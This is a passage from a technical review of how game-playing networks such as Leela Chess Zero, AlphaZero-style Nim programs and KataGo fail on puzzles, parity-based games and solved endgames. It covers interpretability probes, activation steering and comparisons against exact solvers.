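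Sandmann and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes. But in more than half of these puzzles, the correct move remained the top choice without either connection. In some of them, the intermediate solution may come from a general bias towards captures and checks, as the layer 0 readout did in the mate-in-two puzzle.

Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones. Probes on an untrained network were also less accurate on forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap comes from the positions themselves. The probe and patching results together are good evidence that look-ahead still operates in most forgotten puzzles, but weaker evidence that it produced the correct intermediate answer in any particular one.

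### Disagreement between the value head and the policy head

In the mate-in-two puzzle, the policy head gives the queen capture a probability of only 5.8%. But when run on the position after the capture, the value head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning, compared with at most 0.3% after any other legal move. Across the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the value head favours the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases.

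A wrong move from the policy head is therefore poor evidence that the value head misjudges the move's result. The same network could play differently if a program tried every legal move and chose the one with the best evaluation. In the mate-in-two puzzle, that program would capture on f1 and win. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained chooses its moves by rating each one, so its mistakes are better evidence about its evaluations.

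The value head does much worse on the puzzle position itself. Before Black moves in the mate-in-two puzzle, it gives Black a 96.0% chance of losing, even though Black has a forced win. The averages follow the same pattern:

| Puzzles | Win, before the move (%) | Draw, before the move (%) | Loss, before the move (%) | Win, after the correct move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6 | 42.1 | 36.3 | 75.6 |
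| Solved | 63.0 | 21.6 | 15.4 | 88.6 |

Given the puzzle position, both heads usually miss the win. The value head recognises it only in the position one move later, so, as Sandmann and colleagues point out, the two heads do not contradict each other about the same input.

With perfect play, a position is worth as much as the best position the player can move to. The value head's estimates for forgotten puzzles clearly break this rule, since they rise from 21.6% to 75.6% when the player makes the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues explain this by noting that the value head learns to predict the results of self-play, not of perfect play. Its estimate should then be an average over the moves the player is likely to choose:

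V(s) = Σ π(m | s) · V(s after m),

where π(m | s) is the probability of move m in position s. When they used the policy head's probabilities for π, the right-hand side gave an average winning chance of 23.0% for forgotten puzzles, close to the value head's 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% came from the correct move, which still had an average probability of 16.9%.

However, the players in Leela's training games choose their moves by search, not with the policy head alone. When Sandmann and colleagues ran a search with the training settings on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. If players chose moves in those proportions, they would win about 70% of the time on average (0.931 × 75.6%). The value head's 21.6% is far below that, so it is a poor forecast even of the kind of play the head was trained on. Both heads take the same final activations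 as input, and they probably miss the win for a related reason.

A test of the value head can therefore give opposite results depending on whether it uses the position before or after the sacrifice. The value head's evaluation usually doesn't reflect the forced win before the sacrifice, but it is usually accurate afterward. Looking only at the network's moves would not reveal that the later evaluations are accurate.

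### A late shift towards safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the last layers favour safe play, and that this outweighs the solution found by look-ahead. To measure such preferences, they used Stockfish 8's hand-written scores, the same ones that McGrath and colleagues had used as probe targets. They took 10,000 positions from games between computer programs and calculated how much each legal move would change a score c, such as king safety. They then averaged these changes using each layer's move probabilities π_ℓ:

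Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)].

From about layer 11, the readouts increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They give less weight to moves that create threats or expose the enemy king.

This trend could reflect better play. Between layer 12 and the output, the rating rises by about 900 points, and strong players avoid many attacks that weak players try. The late layers also correct some reckless choices. In one puzzle that the network solves, the readouts at layers 9 and 10 put nearly half the probability on a queen check that loses the queen for nothing. The output instead gives 87.5% to a knight sacrifice that forces mate.

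### Steering against safety concepts

To test for a causal link, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations. For each Stockfish score and each layer, they found the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the output's preference for that score. They averaged this direction over squares and positions, which gave a single list of 768 numbers, v, with length 1. They then added a multiple of v to the activations of every square:

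h_new = h + a · M · v,

where M is the average length of the activations at that layer and a sets the strength. A negative a reduces the preference.

The best setting, at layer 13 with a = −0.5, reduced the preference for moves that limit the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved in a test set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles outside that test set.

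Choosing the best of many settings can exaggerate an effect. Sandmann and colleagues therefore selected the concept, layer and strength on a random half of the 10,000 puzzles and tested them on the other half. They repeated this for 200 splits, selecting a safety-related concept every time and opponent threats at layer 13 in 180 of them. The average solve rate on the test halves was 92.3%. Steering in random directions helped much less, so the improvement did not come from disturbing the activations in general.

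Besides forgotten puzzles, steering solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, and these account for nearly half of the 519 gains. Later layers could not have overridden a correct first choice in these puzzles, because no layer had made one. Steering may have made the network more aggressive in general, which helps in a collection where the answer is so often a forcing move. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles favour such moves by design, and the 129 losses show that extra aggression sometimes hurts.

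They tested a simpler version of this objection, that the safety concepts merely stand in for types of move such as captures and checks. Stockfish's concepts that better distinguished these move types did tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicted, and opponent threats was the largest exception. This makes it less likely that steering only adds a preference for captures and checks, but it does not rule out a broader preference for risk.

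Steering at an early layer provides more specific evidence of an override. When Sandmann and colleagues steered at layer 2 towards exposing the enemy king, the network solved 92.1% of the puzzles, including 240 forgotten ones. In those 240, the correct move's probability stayed close to its unsteered values through the intermediate layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the final layer. Steering seems to have weakened the step that overrides the solution rather than strengthened the solution beforehand.

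There is good evidence that late layers can suppress a correct sacrifice, and that steering the network away from safe play often restores it. It is less certain that a preference for safety caused the original mistake, because the same steering would also help a network that had simply failed to find an attacking move. Researchers could separate these explanations with positions where a tempting sacrifice fails. The steered network should still avoid these sacrifices if it has only lost an unwarranted bias against sacrificing, but it would play more of them if it has become more aggressive in general. Full games between the steered and unsteered networks would also show whether the gain extends beyond puzzles.

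### The training target and what search repairs

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether Leela's policy head avoids these sacrifices because the search that trains it also avoids them. They calculated the target that training would assign to each puzzle. The target's top move was correct in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles, so training directly on them would have moved the network towards the right answer.

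They then compared the target with the policies at layer 13 and in the output using cross-entropy, the measure of mismatch used in the policy part of the training loss. The last layer increased the mismatch from 1.716 to 2.223 on forgotten puzzles and reduced it from 1.026 to 0.523 on solved ones. These changes are about the same size, but there are 2.7 times as many solved puzzles, so the last layer reduces the average mismatch over both sets by about 0.23. Training can keep a late adjustment that spoils thousands of correct solutions if it improves enough other positions, much as it can keep a correlated shortcut that is wrong only on rare boards.

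A short search corrects most of these mistakes. At each step, Leela's search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(m) + c · P(m) · √N / (1 + n(m)),

where Q(m) is the average evaluation of the positions examined after move m, P(m) is its probability from the policy head, n(m) is the number of visits it has received, N is the total for all moves, and c controls how much the search explores. A low P(m) delays the first visit. After that visit, Q(m) reflects the value head's judgement of the new position. In the mate-in-two puzzle, Q would be close to +1 for the queen capture and close to −1 for every other move, so the search would quickly concentrate on the capture.

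Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search on all the forgotten puzzles, first with its normal policy and then with the policy read from layer 13. The value head was the same in both cases.

| Maximum visits | Solved with the output policy (%) | Solved with the layer-13 policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 |
| 32 | 78.3 | 86.4 |
| 128 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| 800 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
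| 2,048 | 99.1 | 99.3 |

The 0% in the first row is there because these puzzles are, by definition, ones the normal policy misses. The rest of that column shows how much the search gains from the value head's evaluations of later positions. With ordinary match settings, the engine would not play most of the policy head's mistaken moves on these puzzles.

The exceptions are mostly failures of the value head. In 49 forgotten puzzles, the search with training settings did not rank the correct move first, although Stockfish confirms that the move wins. In most of these, the value head rates the position after the correct move as losing, so the search soon shifts to other moves. KataGo has a similar problem with circular groups, where its search relies on the value head's mistaken evaluation until it gets close to the capture. In both programs, search works better when a good move has a low probability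 than when a good position has a low value.

Sandmann and colleagues do not identify the components that produce the preference for safety, and they intervene on only one network. They did find forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, with 10 or 15 layers and different widths. They also note that Stockfish's scores are only stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and that their measure considers the effects of a single move. The way Leela normalises its activations could also contribute, but no Leela network with the main alternative design exists for comparison.

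Their interventions measure changes in move probabilities, so they don't explain why the value head also misses the win before the sacrifice. One could test this directly by steering the network in the same way and recording its value estimate for the puzzle position. If the estimate rose in positions where the sacrifice wins but not in similar positions where it fails, the late layers would be suppressing a correct evaluation as well as a correct move.

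## Games whose winning rule is known exactly

Researchers usually check a chess or Go network's evaluations against Stockfish, a deep search or an expert, all of which can err. Some simpler games have a complete mathematical solution, so researchers can tell whether each evaluation is right, even in positions that hardly ever occur in training. In the simplest of these games, they also know in advance which concept a correct value function has to compute.

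### Nim and the nim-sum

In Nim, players take turns removing counters from several piles. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single pile. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an *impartial* game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position.

The winner depends on the *nim-sum* of the pile sizes. To compute it, write each size in binary and add up the columns without carrying. A column gives 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For piles of 3, 4 and 5:

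| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For piles of 3, 4 and 5, the nim-sum is 010 in binary, or 2. The player to move can force a win if the nim-sum is not zero, and loses against perfect play if it is zero. The player to move can therefore force a win from this position.

The rule works because every move changes exactly one pile, so a move from a nim-sum of zero always makes it nonzero. From a nonzero nim-sum X, a player can always make the nim-sum zero by reducing some pile x to x ⊕ X, where ⊕ is the same addition without carrying. This move is legal only if x ⊕ X is smaller than x. In the example, 3 ⊕ 2 = 1, 4 ⊕ 2 = 6 and 5 ⊕ 2 = 7, so the only winning move reduces the pile of 3 to 1. A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero every time eventually leaves an empty board, and so takes the last counter.

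The true value of a position is therefore +1 if the nim-sum is nonzero and −1 if it is zero. Nothing else about the position affects its value, so the nim-sum is a required concept in the strictest sense.

### Why partial information does not help

Each binary digit of the nim-sum is a *parity*, which records whether a count is odd or even. Suppose x₁, …, xₙ are random bits and a network sees all but the last. Then

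P(x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ = 1 | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1/2,

whatever the visible bits are. A network that takes n − 1 of the bits into account predicts the parity no better than one that ignores them all.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026) contrasts this with chess and Go. Half of a chess board still gives a rough idea of who is winning, so a network can start from crude correlations and refine them, but parity offers no such correlations. This is strictly true only for random bits. Positions from self-play are not random, so a network may still find some patterns in them.

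### Self-play training on Nim

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on three Nim boards. The smallest starts with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the second adds a pile of 11, and the third adds another of 13. The input is a row of ones and zeros that shows which counters remain, with −1 between piles. The network is an LSTM, which processes the row one number at a time and retains information from earlier numbers. Its 128 units feed a policy head and a value head. The search ran 50, 60 and 100 simulations per move, from the smallest board to the largest.

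The policy head's favourite move was correct far more often than a random move on five piles, but hardly more often on seven. The value head also got worse as the board grew:

| Piles | Possible positions | Value head's accuracy (%) | Accuracy of always predicting a win (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90 | 90.0 |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60 | 92.5 |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50 | 93.6 |

The last column comes from counting the positions whose nim-sum is zero. Zhou and Riis compare the value head with a coin flip, which would score 50%, but winning positions greatly outnumber losing ones. On five piles they tested every position, so the value head's 90% is no better than the score for always predicting a win. That 90% is therefore poor evidence that the network learned the nim-sum. On the larger boards they tested 10,000 random positions. If winning positions were as common in those samples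 as on the whole board, the value head did much worse than always predicting a win. Separate scores for winning and losing positions would be more informative.

The starting position of the seven-pile game has a nim-sum of 15 and three winning moves, which reduce the pile of 9 to 6, the pile of 11 to 4 or the pile of 13 to 2. (The paper gives the first of these as 9 to 2, which loses.) The policy head gave nearly the same probability to all 49 legal moves, and the value head rated the resulting positions close to zero, whether the move was winning or losing. After more than four million simulations, only 1.15% of the search's visits had gone to reducing 11 to 4 and 0.65% to reducing 13 to 2. An equal split would have given each move about 2%.

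The five-pile program also misjudged some positions. At the start of the game, it gave 97.9% probability to the only winning move, which removes the pile of 9. But with piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to a losing move that reduces the pile of 9 to one counter. The only winning move reduces it to two. The search tried that winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million. It would have tried the move more often if the value head had given the resulting position a high value, so the value head probably misjudged that position as well.

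### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A *champion* gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position. An *expert* finds the best move in every legal position. A champion can steer the game towards positions it knows without learning how to play the others.

In their example, the game starts with one pile of two counters and 100 piles of one. The first player can take both counters from the larger pile. Every later move then removes a whole pile, and because 100 is even, the first player takes the last one. Memorising that first move is enough to become a champion. An expert must also handle positions where the pile of two is still there but some of the single counters are gone. The right move is then to take two counters from that pile if the number of single piles is even, and one if it is odd. Choosing correctly requires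 computing the parity of up to 100 bits, in positions that a champion moving first never reaches.

Match results can establish at most champion mastery. Zhou and Riis measured champion mastery with Elo ratings, which rose on all three boards, though on seven piles they levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. But these ratings compare each program only with its own earlier versions, so a program's rating could rise without the program ever being able to beat a perfect player. KataGo is not a champion by the strict definition either, since it lost games involving circular groups from the normal starting position.

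### Noisy labels and two control experiments

In self-play, a winning position gets the wrong label if its owner later throws the game away. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, illustrates how such errors could accumulate. If each of L later moves independently flips the result with probability ε, the label is correct with probability

(1 + (1 − 2ε)^L) / 2.

With ε = 1% and 50 moves, that is about 68%. Riis cautions that this is only an illustration, because real mistakes may not flip the result and may not be independent.

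In earlier experiments, Zhou and Riis found that when a modest share of the labels were wrong, networks could only guess the parity of moderately long strings. They argue that this prevents the cycle of improvement that AlphaZero relies on, because a poor network plays poor games, whose results are too noisy to improve it. Early results in chess are noisy too, but even a crude evaluation helps, so the next games are slightly more informative.

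To test whether self-play was the problem, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-pile network with a lookup table that stored a separate policy and value for each position. The table's policy was about 80% accurate, roughly twice as accurate as the network's. Self-play on this board therefore produced enough information to choose good moves, but the network failed to generalise from it. The table and the network were about equally accurate on values, but that comparison is not very informative because always predicting a win scores 90%.

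A second control divided the same five piles between the players, who could take counters only from their own piles and lost when they ran out. The best strategy is always to take a single counter, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis conclude that parity was the main obstacle in ordinary Nim. The result shows that the program and the board representation work, but this variant is easier than ordinary Nim in nearly every way, so it cannot isolate parity as the cause. A better control would be a game in which the right move still varies with the position but depends on a sum or a comparison instead of parity.

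### Supplying the previous position

Riis proposes giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player has reduced 3 to 1 in the earlier example, leaving 1, 4 and 5, and the opponent reduces 4 to 2. The nim-sum was zero before the opponent's move and only one pile has changed, so the player can calculate the new nim-sum from that pile alone, as 4 ⊕ 2 = 6. Reducing 5 to 5 ⊕ 6 = 3 then leaves 1, 2 and 3, which makes the nim-sum zero again.

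In general, if the opponent changes a pile from x to x′, then

new nim-sum = old nim-sum ⊕ (x ⊕ x′).

The change x ⊕ x′ equals the new nim-sum only if the old one was zero.

Riis tested this on 20 piles of up to 15 counters, with the sizes written in binary. A teacher program moved to a nim-sum of zero, an opponent moved at random, and the network learned from a million examples to predict the correct replies. It had two hidden layers of 256 units and no value head. A network given only the current position chose a correct reply about 8% of the time. One also given the position before the opponent's move reached 54% after 23 passes through the data, 99% after 67 and more than 99.99% after 178. At the 54% stage, nearly all its mistakes were wrong only in the lowest binary digit.

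These results come from a single training run with perfect labels, and Riis does not claim that self-play would discover the same rule. They also do not show that the network computes the nim-sum. In every training example, the earlier position had a nim-sum of zero, so the change in one pile always equalled the nim-sum of the whole board. The simplest explanation is that the network learned this shortcut.

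The shortcut fails whenever the earlier nim-sum was not zero, for example after the player's own mistake, and it does not help on the first move. Riis gives the example of a single pile of two counters, where taking both wins at once. A player who can only match the opponent's last change, and otherwise takes one counter, loses. In a game that starts with a winning position, the shortcut and a memorised first move would be enough for a champion but not for an expert. Researchers could test whether the network has learned the concept by giving it pairs in which the earlier nim-sum is nonzero. Riis leaves tests on such unfamiliar data to future work.

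Riis also describes methods that work from any position. One plays the game out under several simple policies, each designed so that the winner of the game depends on part of the nim-sum. Together, trained imitations of four such policies correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost, although two of the four often gave the wrong result on their own. Another method reads the piles one at a time and keeps a running nim-sum.

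Riis proves that a certain class of shallow networks cannot find the winning moves on arbitrarily large boards from the current position alone. This theorem does not explain why the network that Zhou and Riis trained failed on seven piles. That network was an LSTM, which reads its input step by step and could in principle keep a running nim-sum, so it probably could have represented the rule but did not learn it.

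### Chomp and Connect Four

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) extended these tests to two other solved games, Chomp and Connect Four. In Chomp, a player chooses a square on a grid and removes it along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. Chomp is impartial, and Sprague and Grundy proved that every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim pile. The size of that pile is the position's *Grundy number*, and the player to move loses if it is zero. A solver can compute these numbers by working backwards from the end of the game, but no simple formula is known for rectangular boards. Connect Four is not impartial, but it also has an exact solver.

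Kong and colleagues compared standard AlphaZero training with two modified versions. One gave the network the three most recent positions, following Riis. The other added a term to the training loss that pulled the policy head towards the solver's best moves. They scored 60 full games for each program, as well as some positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Moves matching the solver (%) | Games without a mistake | Random positions matched |
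|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Standard | 60.9 | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| | Three positions | 48.3 | 0 of 60 | 6 of 34 |
| | Solver's moves | 94.8 | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Standard | 47.4 | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| | Three positions | 46.3 | 0 of 60 | 10 of 35 |
| | Solver's moves | 100 | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5 | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| | Solver's moves | 84.9 | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

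On these rectangular Chomp boards, the standard program's first move was always wrong. But on square boards, which have a simple solution, it matched the solver on every winning turn of the sample games. To win on a square board, the first player takes the square diagonally next to the corner, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then answers each of the opponent's moves in one with the same move in the other.

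Extra positions did not help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because a Chomp move can remove a large block of squares, so comparing two boards does not reveal a simple change to cancel out. The difference in training could also explain the result, since Riis used perfect labels and Kong and colleagues used self-play. Supplying extra positions together with the solver's moves would help separate the two explanations.

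The 10 × 11 program trained on the solver's moves shows the difference between a champion and an expert. It made no mistakes in 60 games from the normal start, but it chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. The Connect Four scores may slightly understate the quality of play, because that game's solver gives faster wins a higher score and could count a slower win as a mistake.

Kong and colleagues also measured how often the player to move went on to win from positions that were lost with perfect play, which is one kind of label noise. This happened in 14.4% of such positions in the standard program's Connect Four games, but in only 3% to 4% in Chomp, even though the program matched the solver less often in Chomp. This noise therefore cannot fully explain the poor play.

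These scores are about moves, so they are only indirect evidence about the value head. The value head can be wrong even when the program plays perfectly, as Grupen and colleagues found in noughts and crosses.

### Chess endgames with perfect answers

Chess as a whole is unsolved, but *endgame tablebases* list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, kings included. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used these tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero in *On the Road to Perfection?*. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table gives the mistakes a strong Leela network made on all the four-piece positions they tested, where two of the four pieces are the kings.

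| Pieces | Positions | Mistakes by the policy head | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Overall, the policy head made a mistake in 0.23% of these positions, and the search made a mistake in about one in 29,000. A network from early in training made mistakes in 10%. Leela has therefore nearly mastered these endings, and unlike the Nim programs, it kept improving with training.

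The remaining mistakes were more frequent in unusual positions. Only 3.4% of the positions with a queen against a rook are draws, and the policy head went wrong in about 2% of those, compared with about 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also sorted positions by *decision depth*, which for a win is the number of moves to checkmate, and found that the policy head made more mistakes at depths with fewer positions. In a longer thesis on the same experiments, Haque (2021) concludes that its accuracy depended more on the number of positions at a given depth than on the depth itself. This fits the idea that training neglects rare positions, but the counts come from the tablebases, and positions that are rare there may not be rare in Leela's training games.

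Some mistakes came from the value head. In one position, the policy head slightly favored a winning pawn move, but the value head rated a drawing king move higher. The search chose the king move at every budget tested up to 1,600 simulations and settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700. In another position, both heads favored a drawing move, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win. The thesis concludes that search can make play worse if the value head is consistently wrong about the positions that follow.

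*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested a different Leela network without search on endings with up to five pieces. The network made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. The rate was about 3.5% when White had a bishop and a knight against a pawn. With a rook against a pawn, the paper's counts imply that the network missed about 0.14% of wins when White was already attacking the pawn and 1.6% when the pawn was safe. White often has an obvious winning move when the pawn is attacked, but may have to plan a chase when it is safe.

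### How far Nim bears on chess and Go

Zhou and Riis argue that similar problems occur in chess, especially in endgames that involve *zugzwang*, where a player would be fine if they could pass but every legal move makes their position worse. The result can then depend on who runs out of harmless moves first. They composed a position in which pawn moves work like taking one or two counters from piles of three and two. Leela's policy head gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But the example counts against their argument as applied to value functions, because Leela's value head gave White a 90.3% chance of winning after the correct move and 18.4% after the losing one. The search corrected the policy head's choice almost immediately.

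The other examples are forced checkmates. In one, Leela's policy head gave the wrong move a higher probability, but the search found the mate after examining 15 positions. In another, from a game against Stockfish, Leela missed a mate in five even after examining more than a million positions. These are blind spots, but there is no sign that they involve parity.

An obvious objection is that most chess and Go positions do not depend on parity. A slightly wrong count of the pieces or territory is usually still informative. In a Go capturing race, an error of one liberty matters only when the two counts are close, whereas in Nim an error of one counter can matter in any position. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), an announcement of the Nim research, states that the results do not diminish the achievements of self-play in chess and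 Go. Leela's low error rate in pawn endings, where zugzwang is common, supports the objection, at least for boards with few pieces.

The failure in Nim is easier to detect than the one with circular groups, which ordinary games rarely expose. An incomplete nim-sum is useless, so a network that fails to learn the whole rule plays badly in most positions.

Some Go endgames are closer to Nim. The board can split into separate regions, and winning may depend on playing in them in exactly the right order. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared KataGo with an exact solver on such positions. The hardest set was 22 composed problems in which White, to move, can win by half a point. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and 74% with 100 visits. More search raised the success rate at first but later lowered it. In one problem, KataGo gave losing moves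 win rates as high as those of the winning ones, and a longer search switched from a winning move to a losing one.

Husna and Müller found that the network had not learned the correct relative values of moves in long corridors, and often preferred a simple capture to a corridor move worth slightly more. Such an error rarely changes the winner, because few games are that close. KataGo did much better on 126 positions from perfect continuations of some of these problems, finding a winning move in 98% of them with 100 visits. Many of those positions had several winning moves, so a rough estimate of each move's value was often enough to find one.
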